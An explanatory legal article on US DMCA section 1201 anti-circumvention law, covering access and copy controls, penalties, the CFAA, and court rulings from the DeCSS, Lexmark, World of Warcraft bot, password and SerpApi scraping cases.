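# Anti-circumvention laws, security research and AI agents

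## What anti-circumvention laws prohibit

Anti-circumvention laws make it unlawful to get past the technical locks that guard copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc or the password on a subscription website. The best known is section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Section 1201 applies to breaking the lock and to making or supplying the means of breaking it, whereas ordinary copyright law governs what people do with the work, such as copying it, selling copies or performing it in public.

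Film studios were among the first to sue under section 1201, but the law also affects people who take software apart to look for security flaws, because copyright covers software and much of it is protected by some kind of lock. More recently, it has affected companies that scrape websites, meaning they collect data from them automatically. By May 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers (2026), plaintiffs had filed more than twenty suits under section 1201 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data.

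### Copyright, fair use and locks

Copyright protects original works such as books, songs, films and computer programs. It gives the owner a few exclusive rights, chiefly to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. These rights don't cover reading or watching a work, so a person who reads a borrowed novel does not infringe copyright.

The most important limit on these rights in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. The law sets no fixed amount that may be copied. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. A critic who puts thirty seconds of a film into a video review has a good claim to fair use, while someone who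 uploads the whole film has almost none. Fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, and whether it is also a defense to circumvention is an important separate question.

A technical lock, or "technological measure" in the statute, is any mechanism that restricts access to a work or some use of it. The standard example is the encryption on film DVDs. In mid-1996 the film studios, with help from electronics and computer companies, settled on a scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Judge Newman (2001) described how it works in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, a federal appeal ruling. An algorithm turns the film into gibberish, and a set of keys, which are strings of 0s and 1s, turns it back. The studios licensed the keys to makers of DVD players for an administrative fee, on condition that the makers kept them secret. A player with the keys shows the film but doesn't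 let the viewer copy the file.

This scheme is an access control, a measure that limits who can reach the work at all, because it keeps out anyone without a licensed player. It is also a copy control, a measure that limits what people can do with a work they can reach, because it stops the viewer from saving the film.

### Why copyright owners wanted a law about locks

The studios feared digital piracy because digital copies lose no visible quality and anyone with an internet connection can share them. They held back digital films until they had both encryption and licences in place, and began selling DVDs in 1997. But once one person works out how to break the encryption and publishes the method, others can use it on any film protected the same way. Copyright owners could still sue the people who made copies, if they could find them. Congress, in Newman's account, doubted that this would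 be enough and wanted to stop piracy earlier, before anyone had copied the work.

Legislators also made an economic argument. In *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998), the report accompanying the Senate bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee argued that copyright owners would hesitate to put their works on the internet without reasonable assurance against massive piracy. The history of the DVD supports this only in part. The studios waited for copy protection before releasing films on DVD, but not for a law against circumventing it, since they were selling discs a year before the DMCA passed.

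The committee counted the film, recording, software and publishing industries among the bill's supporters, and cited the $60.18 billion that US copyright industries had earned in foreign sales and exports in 1996. Telephone companies and internet providers also backed the bill, because another part of the same Act limited their liability for infringement by their customers. The committee approved the bill 18–0.

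That bargain took several years to reach. A government task force began work on digital copyright in 1993 and recommended changes in 1995, but the resulting bill stalled, largely over the liability of internet providers. In December 1996, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) conference in Geneva adopted two new treaties. The draft of one, the WIPO Copyright Treaty, banned circumvention devices, but the ban proved controversial and delegates replaced it with a milder provision, Article 11. It requires member countries to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of technological measures that authors use in exercising their rights, but lets each country decide how. The United States responded with section 1201, which President Clinton signed into law in October 1998 with the rest of the DMCA.

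### The act ban

The central prohibition is section 1201(a)(1)(A), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. It forbids circumventing any technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A person circumvents a measure if, without the copyright owner's authority, she descrambles or decrypts the work, or finds some other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. The statute also defines when a measure "effectively" controls access, and that definition has been the subject of much litigation.

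The prohibition does not mention copying. If a person buys a film disc and runs a program that decrypts the film so that she can watch it on a computer with no licensed player, the plain words cover what she did, even if she makes no copy for anyone else. She has decrypted an encrypted work without the studio's authority, because the studio gave that authority to the makers of licensed players and not to her. Some courts have required a connection to infringement before finding a violation, but judges are divided on this.

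In *WIPO Copyright Treaties Implementation and On-Line Copyright Infringement Liability Limitation* (1998), the House Judiciary Committee called circumvention "the electronic equivalent of breaking into a locked room" to get a copy of a book. The analogy fits a person who defeats the password on a paid archive. It fits rather badly when a person breaks the lock on a disc she bought, because she already owns that copy.

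Congress postponed the act ban for two years, and it took effect on 28 October 2000. The first temporary exemptions took effect the same day, under a rule from the U.S. Copyright Office. The Office still runs the exemption process every three years and has begun the tenth round.

### The tool ban

The second prohibition applies to suppliers. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids anyone to "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" technology for getting past access controls. This includes products, devices, components and services, so the prohibition covers a shop that decrypts customers' discs for a fee as well as a company that sells decryption software.

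A tool falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests: its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention, or its seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. The House committee wanted to ban what it called "black boxes" without banning video recorders and personal computers, and the first two tests roughly achieve this. The third is more likely to affect ordinary software, because an otherwise lawful file utility falls under the ban once its seller advertises it as the way to unlock film discs.

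The leading early case on this ban concerned DVDs. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player, extracted the keys and wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The evidence suggested that Johansen wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system for which no licensed player existed. That November Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS on its website with an article about it. Eight film studios sued him in January 2000.

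The studios sued Corley under section 1201(a)(2) for distributing a program, not for decrypting a film. The ban on circumvention itself would not take effect for another nine months. The trial court held that Corley clearly violated section 1201(a)(2) by posting DeCSS, and that he also violated it by linking to copies on other websites in the way he did. It treated Johansen's wish for a Linux player as irrelevant. Corley also pointed out that people needed DeCSS for some fair uses of films, but the court found this immaterial to his liability under the statute. Newman's court upheld the resulting order against him.

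Section 1201(b) applies the same tool ban, with the same three tests, to copy controls. The two provisions protect different things, and the Senate committee stressed that many devices will violate only one of them. The definitions also differ slightly, because the one for access controls specifies that circumvention is done without the copyright owner's authority, while the one for copy controls omits those words.

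### The empty cell

Put together, the provisions form a grid with one gap in it.

| | Access control (who can reach the work) | Copy control (what people can do with it) |
|---|---|---|
| **The act:** breaking the lock | Unlawful under section 1201(a)(1) | No ban |
| **The tool:** making, offering or providing the means | Unlawful under section 1201(a)(2) | Unlawful under section 1201(b) |

Suppose a studio sold an unencrypted disc that any drive could play, with a code on it that made copying software stop. Section 1201 does not forbid a buyer from bypassing this copy control to copy the film, but a company that sold a program for doing so would violate section 1201(b). Ordinary copyright law would decide whether the buyer's copy was an infringement or a fair use.

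Two official explanations from 1998 give different reasons why the Act bans breaking access controls but not copy controls. *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998), the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the Act, attributes the difference to fair use. Copying can be lawful, so Congress left people free to break a lock that only prevents copying, but fair use is no defence to gaining unauthorised access. The Senate committee reasoned that copyright law already forbade infringing copies, so a new ban on the conduct would have added nothing, whereas breaking an access control had never been unlawful before. The first is a reason to protect the person who copies and the second is only a reason not to forbid the same thing twice, but in practice the result is the same, because legality depends on the copying and not on breaking the lock.

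This freedom may be of little practical use, because most people cannot write their own circumvention program and the tool ban stops anyone from selling them one. Writing one may also be illegal, because the ban covers "manufacture". The ban's closing words, "or otherwise traffic in", suggest that Congress was targeting dealers. But the tool ban for access controls has an exception that lets encryption researchers develop tools for their own use, which would have been pointless if private toolmaking were already lawful.

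The larger difficulty is that an owner can close the gap by building the copy control into an access control, as is done on film discs. The federal court in *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* found that the industries had developed CSS to allow secure playback "while preventing copying". A critic who wants thirty seconds of a film for a review may have the right to copy them, but she has to decrypt the disc to reach the file, and the law prohibits that as circumvention of an access control.

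The House committee seems to have expected a different result. It wrote that a person could not circumvent to gain unauthorised access but could do so to make fair use of a lawfully acquired work. That distinction works where one lock controls access and a separate one restricts copying, but not where a single layer of encryption does both. The committee was also describing a draft. The final Act instead gave people like the critic the three-yearly exemptions, which lift the ban on circumvention itself for particular kinds of work but leave the ban on tools in place.

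### What a violation costs

"Any person injured" by a violation may sue in federal court, so someone other than the copyright owner can at least try. The court can order the defendant to stop, and it can impound the devices involved. In a final judgment, it can order the devices altered or destroyed. It can also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

An injured party can choose to recover either its actual losses plus any profits the violator made from the violation, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages range from $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". The court can triple the award if the violator breaks the law again within three years of a judgment. It can reduce the award, even to nothing, if the violator had no reason to know the conduct was unlawful, and it must waive damages for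 nonprofit libraries, archives, schools and public broadcasters in that position.

Statutory damages for circumvention are $200 to $2,500 per act. A person who decrypts ten discs at home risks $2,000 to $25,000, while a service that decrypts ten thousand risks $2 million to $25 million. Damages for infringement are counted per work instead. *Statutory Damages*, by Stahl and Tashman, gives the starting range as $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, with a ceiling of $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. A defendant who made a thousand copies of one film therefore faces one award for infringement, but could face a thousand for circumvention if each copy needed its own decryption. The anti-circumvention chapter does not define a single "act", so the count is open to argument, and it matters most when software decrypts automatically.

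Criminal liability is narrower than civil liability and applies only to people who violate section 1201 wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offences. Nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters are exempt from criminal penalties. A buyer who decrypts her own disc to watch it would not normally be acting for gain, but she could still face a civil suit.

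### Infringement, website terms and the CFAA

People often confuse section 1201 with other laws that can apply to the same events. The closest of these is copyright infringement, but either violation can happen without the other. Someone who films a movie playing on their television has copied it without breaking a digital lock. Someone who decrypts a disc to watch it on Linux has broken a digital lock but, on most views, has not infringed copyright. Someone who decrypts a disc and uploads the film has done both, and the studio can sue for both. Section 1201(c) preserves every defence to copyright infringement, including fair use, but those defences apply only to the infringement claim.

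A website's terms of service are meant to be a contract between the operator and the visitor. They may forbid automated visits, downloading or account sharing. A visitor who breaks them can lose the account and, if he agreed to the terms, may owe damages under state contract law. Whether he agreed is often the main dispute. Contract law sets no fixed sums for a breach and no prison terms. Written terms also differ from a technical lock, since printing "no copying" on a disc's sleeve does not make the disc harder to copy. Courts do not always separate the two. In 2022, as Chambers recounts, a federal judge in Connecticut relied partly on the wording of YouTube's terms in finding that the site had an access control. That ruling was under appeal in May 2026.

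The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, dates from 1986 and is separate from copyright law. Among other things, it makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by entering it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access, and it allows some victims to sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that database. The test is whether a person may enter the computer, or that part of it, regardless of motive.

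The CFAA does not apply to someone who decrypts a film disc on her own laptop, because she does not access anyone else's computer. Someone who guesses the password to a studio's server and takes an unreleased film has probably violated the CFAA. She has probably also violated section 1201, because the Senate committee's example of circumvention was bypassing a password. Section 1201 has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but a researcher who violates the CFAA in the process cannot use either one.

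## What counts as a lock that controls access

The act ban and the access-control half of the tool ban both apply only where a technological measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Without such a measure, a defendant violates neither ban, however underhand the conduct. Section 1201(a)(3) defines both controlling access and circumventing, and courts have disagreed about much of the wording.

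### The wording

Congress did not define the term "technological measure." According to Chambers, the Connecticut judge in the YouTube case read it to include measures that are not "effective." That seems right, since otherwise the word "effectively" in the statute would add nothing. Almost any technical barrier therefore counts as a technological measure, and the real test is whether it effectively controls access.

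A lock controls access to a work if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", a person has to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. The phrase about ordinary operation points to normal use, so the test is what a legitimate user must do to gain access, even if a clever attacker can skip that step.

The definition of a copy control is looser than that of an access control. A copy control qualifies if it "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" the exercise of one of the copyright owner's rights, whereas an access control has to make entry conditional on something. A notice that says "subscribers only" is not an access control because a visitor can ignore it, and a New York judge dismissed a claim based on a robots.txt file for much the same reason. Under section 1201(c)(3), makers of electronics and computing products need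 not design them to respond to any particular technological measure, provided the products do not otherwise violate the ban on circumvention tools.

A password is the clearest example of "information", and the keys to a film disc also qualify. "Process" is broader. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a case about an online game, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted an automatic scan of the player's computer as a process, although the player had nothing to type and might not have known about the scan. None of the rulings discussed here depends on the meaning of "treatment".

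Both definitions depend on the copyright owner's authority. A measure controls access only if the owner has authorised the step it requires, which was easy to show in the game case because the game's publisher had built the scan itself. Circumventing means getting past a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the appeals courts disagree about what the owner must have authorised. A woman who buys a film disc has the studio's permission to watch the film. If that were enough, decrypting her own disc would never count as circumvention. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, held that the owner must have authorised a person to get past the lock, not just to see the work. The Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, disagreed in 2004, requiring the plaintiff to show that a device gives people access the owner has not permitted.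 The Ninth Circuit considered both positions and sided with the Second.

The definition of circumvention has seven verbs. "Descramble" and "decrypt" describe what a person does to the work, while "avoid", "bypass", "remove", "deactivate" and "impair" describe what a person does to the lock. The difference matters a great deal for passwords but little for film discs.

### A weak lock is still a lock

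The encryption on movie DVDs was already broken when the studios sued Corley and others over DeCSS. The defendants argued that such a weak cipher could not "effectively" control access.

In his 2000 trial ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the Southern District of New York rejected the defendants' argument that "effectively" means "successfully". On that reading, the law would cover only locks that nobody could break, whose owners do not need it. Kaplan wrote that this would "withhold protection precisely where protection is essential". He read "effectively" as something closer to "in effect", meaning that the measure has to work as a control when people use it normally.

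The Second Circuit upheld the judgment in 2001, but the appeal was mainly a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds, so the ruling is limited support for Kaplan's reading of "effectively". Other appeals courts have since adopted that reading. The Ninth Circuit requires only "some degree of control over access", and the Sixth Circuit agreed that the lock need not be impervious, because otherwise the Act "would apply only when it is not needed".

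Kaplan's reasoning is hard to fault, but it sets no minimum strength for a lock. A weak lock gets the same legal protection as a strong one, so a defendant gains nothing by proving how easily it broke. Defendants who have won on this definition have usually argued instead that people could reach the work without going through the lock.

### The printer that anyone could read

Lexmark, a printer maker, sold some toner cartridges at a discount to business customers who agreed to use each one once and return it empty. To enforce this, it put a chip on each of these cartridges that performed a "secret handshake" with the printer. The chip and the printer each ran the same publicly available algorithm on data in the chip's memory, and if the results differed, the printer showed an error message and would not work. Static Control Components made a chip that passed the check and sold it to firms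 that refilled used cartridges. Lexmark sued under the tool ban.

The trial judge used a dictionary definition of "access" as "the ability to enter, to obtain, or to make use of". The program that ran the printer was a copyrighted work, and nobody could make use of it without completing the handshake, so he concluded that the handshake controlled access to it. He ordered Static Control to stop selling the chips while the case went on.

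The Sixth Circuit's *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2004) overturned that order. Lexmark had not encrypted the program, so anyone who bought a printer could read the code directly from its memory and copy it without the handshake. Judge Sutton wrote that nobody would say a lock on the back door controls access to a house whose front door has no lock, and that section 1201 does not naturally extend to a measure that "restricts one form of access but leaves another route wide open".

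Lexmark replied that other courts had treated control over use as control over access. Those courts had found an access control on DVDs, where a buyer without a licensed player can't use the film. Sutton answered by distinguishing a program's code from what running it produces. Running the data on a film disc produces a film, which copyright protects, so blocking use blocks access to the protected work. Running the printer's program makes paper feed and a motor turn, and copyright doesn't protect those functions. Copyright protected only the code, which Lexmark had left open for anyone to read.

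Sutton's argument about the program's output seems stronger than the open-door argument. For the open-door argument, the court stressed that Lexmark had directed none of its security at stopping people from reading or copying the program. Another printer maker could encrypt its program to avoid that argument, but the point about paper and motors would still apply. Judge Merritt agreed with the result but wanted to go further and make clear that companies could not use the Act to create "monopolies of manufactured goods" by altering their programs.

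Lexmark had also claimed protection for a second program, stored on the cartridge, which estimated how much toner was left. It came in two versions, of 37 and 55 bytes, and Static Control's chip carried an exact copy. This claim failed too, because the new chip replaced the program and did not give anyone access to it. The judges left the trial court to decide whether so short a program had copyright. They added that if it did not, section 1201 could not protect it, because the statute covers only locks on works "protected under this title", meaning the copyright title of the US Code.

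### The game that was locked in one part

*MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* involved World of Warcraft, an online game that Blizzard released in November 2004 and that eventually had about ten million subscribers. Players install a program on their own computers and pay a subscription to connect to Blizzard's servers. There is no offline version. A character advances through seventy levels by completing quests and killing monsters, and the early levels take a long time.

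In March 2005 a programmer named Michael Donnelly wrote Glider, a bot that moved the mouse and pressed the keys while its user was away. That summer his company, MDY, began selling it for $15 to $25. In September Blizzard launched Warden, which detected Glider, and banned most Glider users. MDY changed Glider to avoid detection, advertised the change, and offered extra protection for $5 a month. By September 2008 it had sold 120,000 licences and brought in $3.5 million.

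Warden had two components. The first scanned the computer's working memory for bots before a player could connect, and refused the connection if it found one. Glider got past this by not loading until the scan had finished. The second ran from time to time during play. It had the computer report parts of the game code in its memory, and disconnected the player if it found patterns that matched known bots. The court rejected MDY's argument that only the first scan could be an access control. It reasoned that a measure can both block access at the start and remove someone who should not have got in, and it treated the two components as one lock.

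The harder question was what Warden controlled access to. MDY sold a tool and did not itself play the game for anyone or enter Blizzard's servers, so it was liable under the tool ban only if the tool was for getting past an access control on a copyrighted work. The courts therefore divided the game into three parts and asked whether Warden controlled access to each.

| Part of the game | Where a player could reach it | Did Warden control access? |
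|---|---|---|
| The program's code | On the player's own hard drive after installation | No |
| Individual images and sounds, more than 400,000 of them | On the same hard drive, using other software to open them | No |
| The live game: moving through the world, meeting monsters and other players | Only while connected to Blizzard's servers | Yes |

The first two rows follow Lexmark. A player who had installed the game could open the files with other software and listen to a monster's roar without connecting to a server, so she never encountered Warden. But the live game existed only while a player was connected to the servers, and Warden controlled that connection. The judges held that this changing audiovisual display was a copyrighted work in its own right, even though it depended partly on what players did.

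MDY was therefore liable under section 1201(a)(2) only for the live game. Glider began as an ordinary automation program before Warden appeared, and Donnelly did not design the first version to avoid detection. But once MDY promoted it as a way to beat Warden, it met the test for tools marketed for circumvention. Blizzard lost its claim under section 1201(b) because Warden did not protect any of Blizzard's rights as a copyright owner. Players had permission to copy the code into memory while playing, and there was no evidence that Warden stopped them from taking screenshots.

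The result is a little strange because a Glider user was a paying subscriber whom Blizzard would have let in if she had played by hand. Warden never checked whether she was entitled to see the game, only what other software was running. One could question whether Warden controlled access to a work or only enforced a rule about behaviour, and McCarthy's *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* makes a similar objection to Google's case for its SearchGuard system. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the scan fit the statute's wording because it was a process required to gain access and the owner had put it there. The court also held that Blizzard did not need to show infringement, a ruling that other courts dispute.

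### Using a valid password without permission

Guessing a password or disabling the page that asks for one is a clear enough case of circumvention. Using somebody else's genuine password is harder to classify.

I.M.S. ran e-Basket, a website that publishers used to track magazine advertising, and gave each client a user name and password. It alleged that a competitor, Berkshire, obtained a client's login, went through eight pages of the service and copied about 85 per cent of its report formats for a rival product. In *I.M.S. Inquiry Management Systems, Ltd. v. Berkshire Information Systems, Inc* (2004), Judge Naomi Buchwald of the Southern District of New York had to decide whether this was circumvention. She believed that no court had ruled on the point before.

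Buchwald held that the password system was an access control, since entering a password is applying information. But she found that Berkshire had not avoided or bypassed the system, because it had entered a password as the system required. Berkshire had bypassed I.M.S.'s permission, but section 1201 does not ban that. In the DVD case, Newman had likened DeCSS to a skeleton key. Buchwald instead compared Berkshire's password to a licensed DVD player that someone had borrowed without asking.

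Federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., in 2005 and in Ohio in 2009 followed her. The plaintiff in the Washington case, *Egilman v. Keller & Heckman*, argued that his case was different because I.M.S. had issued its password to a real customer. The judge thought that if the password worked, it did not matter who had supplied it or how the defendant had got it.

Judges in California took the opposite view. In *Actuate Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation et al* (2010), in the Northern District of California, a software company alleged that IBM had posted its programs on the internet together with the licence keys needed to install them. IBM asked Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero to dismiss the claim based on the *I.M.S.* ruling. He refused and held that "unauthorized use of a password may constitute circumvention". Spero pointed out that Newman had also compared DeCSS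 to a combination that opens a safe, and that a combination is essentially a password.

He relied on two earlier rulings from the same court. In a 2004 case 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, argued much as Berkshire did that its program did not break the encryption but opened it with the authorised key. The judge answered that licensed players had authority to use that key and 321 Studios did not, so its software avoided and bypassed the lock. In 2008 another judge applied this reasoning to a man who had sold a confidential 25-character licence key for Microsoft software.

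Spero concluded that the two lines of cases conflict. He rejected Actuate's argument that using a key is lawful but supplying keys to others is not, because the same definition of circumvention applies to the act ban and to the tool ban for access controls. That distinction could reconcile the rulings, since Berkshire and the defendants in the cases that followed *I.M.S.* had logged in themselves, while the California defendants were distributing keys or software.

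Buchwald's reading fits the words better. The five verbs that describe what a person does to a lock all involve defeating it, and somebody who enters a working password has operated it. The DVD cases can come out the other way without contradicting her, because the definition includes "decrypt an encrypted work," which applies whoever's key the defendant uses, and doesn't mention logging in. But this doesn't justify all of the California reasoning. The passage Spero quoted from the 321 Studios ruling concerned copy controls, whose definition leaves out decryption, and the 321 Studios judge relied only on "avoiding" and "bypassing."

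Later trial rulings have mostly kept to the distinction between operating a lock and defeating it. Evan Brown, a Chicago technology lawyer, describes several of them in a collection of case notes that opens with *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* (2026). In Louisiana in 2019, an employee who had accepted a job with a competitor used her own login to download her employer's files. The judge held that she had abused her access but had not circumvented anything. In Illinois the same year, a company whose software supplier had added a licence check went back to an older version without it. The company cited *I.M.S.* in a motion to dismiss, but the court denied the motion because the company had no password to enter and had removed the check altogether. Also in 2019, a California court found that a company had probably committed circumvention when it used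 cracking files and changed the hardware addresses of eleven computers to make software run.

Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. In 2021 a medical-equipment maker accused a repair company of using fake accounts, with working logins obtained by deception, to reach protected documents and software. The judge refused a preliminary injunction because the manufacturer had not shown irreparable harm, which left open whether this was circumvention. In South Dakota that year, a judge let a claim go ahead against an employer that had allegedly used a smartphone to film an employee's online videos as they played on a screen. Brown doubted that this was circumvention, since the phone captured the picture after it had left the computer and nobody had touched a lock. Brown seems right, and the ruling shows how little a plaintiff may need to allege at the start of a case.

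These are all trial-court decisions, so other judges are free to disagree with them. Conduct that isn't circumvention can also still break other laws. I.M.S. lost its section 1201 claim, but Buchwald allowed its CFAA claim to proceed even though the password was real.

### A checklist for any barrier

A person has probably circumvented an access control if the answer to all six of these questions is yes.

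1. Is there a copyrighted work behind the barrier? A lock that guards only bare facts or a machine's function does not count.
2. Did the copyright owner install the barrier or authorise it?
3. In normal use, must people supply something or go through some process before they reach the work? A request to stay out is not enough, but a feeble lock is.
4. Are the other routes to the same work closed as well?
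5. Did the person defeat, dodge or remove the barrier, as opposed to operating it? Courts disagree about this when the person used someone else's valid password.
6. Did the person lack the owner's authority to get past the barrier? In the Second and Ninth Circuits, permission to see the work does not settle this.

For someone who supplies a tool, questions five and six apply to what the tool does, and the plaintiff must also show that the tool meets one of the three tests in the tool ban. Some courts would add a seventh question, about infringement.

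Two newspaper paywalls show how the answers can differ. On one site, the server sends only the opening paragraph until a subscriber logs in. If a reader gets the rest by running a program that guesses passwords, the answer to every question is yes. On the other site, the server sends the whole article to every visitor and covers it with a login box. A reader who switches her browser to plain-text mode sees the article because it was already on her computer. The answer to the fourth question is probably no, because she is in much the same position as the player who opened the sound file of a monster's roar on her own hard drive. The publisher could still argue that a login was the normal way in and that she avoided it.

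## Whether breaking a lock is unlawful when nothing is infringed

Some courts find a violation of section 1201 only if getting past the lock was connected to copyright infringement, a link lawyers call the infringement nexus. The Federal Circuit held in 2004 that a plaintiff must show this nexus, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that a plaintiff need not. Which rule a court follows could decide whether a buyer who decrypts her own film disc to watch it on Linux has broken the law.

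### The garage door opener

The argument for a nexus comes from *Chamberlain v. Skylink*. Chamberlain sold garage door openers with a "rolling code", which constantly changed the radio signal needed to open the door. Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with these openers without using a rolling code. Chamberlain sued under the tool ban. It argued that the opener contained copyrighted software, that the rolling code controlled access to the software, and that Skylink's remote got past the code. It did not allege that Skylink or any homeowner had infringed its copyright.

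Judge Gajarsa rejected the claim in an opinion that Duke Law's *Anti-Circumvention*, a casebook chapter, reprints in edited form. His argument has four premises.

1. Congress passed section 1201 to help owners protect the rights they already had, without taking away the public's rights. Almost every clause that mentions "access" links it to "protection".
2. If getting past an access control were unlawful in itself, an owner could add a lock and so forbid uses that copyright law allows, even where nobody feared infringement.
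3. That would contradict section 1201(c)(1), which leaves unaffected "rights, remedies, limitations, or defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use".
4. Courts should not read a statute so that it contradicts itself or produces absurd results if another reading is available.

Gajarsa concluded that section 1201 covers only access that bears a "reasonable relationship" to the protections copyright otherwise gives. According to Patently-O's summary, *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004), he read the Act as creating new grounds of liability but no new property right.

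He gave two examples of absurd results. If section 1201 required no link to infringement, someone who disabled a burglar alarm to enter a house full of books and music would violate it, although tort and criminal law already cover burglary. Any manufacturer could also put one copyrighted sentence in its product, wrap it in trivial encryption, and stop customers from using competitors' parts.

The alarm example is weaker than it looks because an access control has to require a step that the copyright owner has authorised, and the books' copyright owners had no part in the homeowner's alarm. The manufacturer example is much stronger because the manufacturer owns the copyright and chooses the lock. Lexmark had tried something similar with toner cartridges.

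The court turned its conclusion into a test for tool-ban claims. The plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright in a work, that someone circumvented a technological measure controlling access to it, and that the defendant's product lets third parties access the work without authorisation in a way that infringes copyright or facilitates infringement. The product must also meet one of the tool ban's three criteria. Chamberlain failed because it could not point to any right that Skylink's remote endangered. Gajarsa added that buyers of an opener have an inherent right to use the software inside it, which Chamberlain could not revoke.

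It is less clear how far *Chamberlain* protects people who use circumvention tools. Gajarsa wrote, in a passage the Ninth Circuit later quoted, that people who use a device that facilitates infringement may be liable under the act ban "whether they infringe or not". DeCSS made copying possible, so under that passage someone who used it only to watch their own disc might still be liable. The passage is hard to reconcile with the decision's broader conclusion that section 1201 covers only access reasonably related to copyright protection.

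### The Ninth Circuit's answer

The Ninth Circuit had to decide this question in *MDY*, a case about a bot that played World of Warcraft. It had already found that players who used the bot broke Blizzard's terms but did not infringe its copyright. If section 1201 required a nexus with infringement, MDY would have escaped liability under it altogether.

Judge Callahan's opinion relied mainly on the act's wording. The ban on tools for defeating copy controls refers to "a right of a copyright owner", while the provisions on access controls refer only to "a work protected under this title". The definition of circumvention also includes descrambling and decrypting, and a person can decrypt a film and watch it without copying, distributing or publicly performing it. Congress also provided for exemptions every three years for users whose noninfringing uses are harmed by the ban on circumvention,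 and there would have been nothing to exempt if the ban had never applied to those uses.

The point about exemptions is the hardest for a defender of *Chamberlain* to answer. Congress referred to "noninfringing uses," which weakens the possible reply that exemptions give certainty to people whose uses are only arguably lawful.

The legislative history supports the same reading. The committees' examples, bypassing a password and breaking into a locked room, do not by themselves infringe copyright. The House Commerce Committee also had in mind businesses such as pay-per-view, which sell temporary access to films rather than copies. Under a nexus requirement, such a business might have no section 1201 claim against someone who watched without paying.

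Callahan thought the Federal Circuit's fears were overstated, and said that policy objections were in any case for Congress to address. She also saw no contradiction with section 1201(c)(1), because a separate right against circumvention under section 1201(a) would leave the defences to infringement unchanged.

The Ninth Circuit has the stronger argument on the statute's text, but *MDY* illustrates the Federal Circuit's worry. The judges refused to treat a breach of Blizzard's ban on bots as copyright infringement, because that would let software owners turn any conduct they disliked into infringement. Blizzard still won under section 1201(a)(2) because it had enforced the ban with an automatic scan.

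Other doctrines can prevent some of these results even if courts don't require a link between circumvention and infringement. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning in the Lexmark printer case would probably have protected Skylink, since a program that opens a garage door produces no copyrighted work when it runs.

### Which courts follow which rule

The Federal Circuit applied its rule again in 2005, but the rule's reach is limited because the court mainly hears patent appeals and, on copyright questions, follows the law of the region a case comes from. In *Chamberlain* it predicted what the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, would decide. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, adopted *Chamberlain* in a 2010 opinion that it later withdrew. In the replacement opinion, the court found no circumvention and did not cite *Chamberlain*.

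The Second Circuit has not settled the point. Its *Corley* ruling said section 1201(a)(2) concerns technologies that prevent access, as opposed to those that prevent copying. Callahan cited that sentence as support. Gajarsa quoted it too, but doubted that the Second Circuit had meant to separate access from the rest of copyright law.

Two rulings in July 2026 left the split unresolved. One, *Reddit v. SerpApi*, concerns SerpApi, which automatically collects Google search results, and Perplexity, an AI company that allegedly used SerpApi's service to gather Reddit posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's case summary, reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York declined to choose a side and held that Reddit's complaint satisfied a nexus requirement anyway. He could do so because Perplexity had allegedly copied the text it reached.

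Eleven days earlier, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed *Google v. SerpApi* in California, where *MDY* is binding. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), she found that Google had not linked its bot-blocking system to copyrighted works whose owners had authorised the system, and she allowed Google to replead part of the case.

### Breaking a lock for a fair use

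The *Corley* defendants argued that section 1201(c)(1) allowed people to decrypt a film in order to make fair use of it. The Second Circuit found this reading implausible. It held that section 1201 targets getting past digital walls, and that (c)(1) only clarifies that the Act does not govern how people use the material afterwards. A fair use therefore stays fair even if the material was obtained by unlawful circumvention.

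A critic who decrypts a disc to use a thirty-second clip can plead fair use if the studio sues her for infringement, but under *Corley* that defense is unavailable if the studio sues her for circumvention. Unless an exemption covers her, she could owe statutory damages for decrypting the disc even if she was entitled to use the clip.

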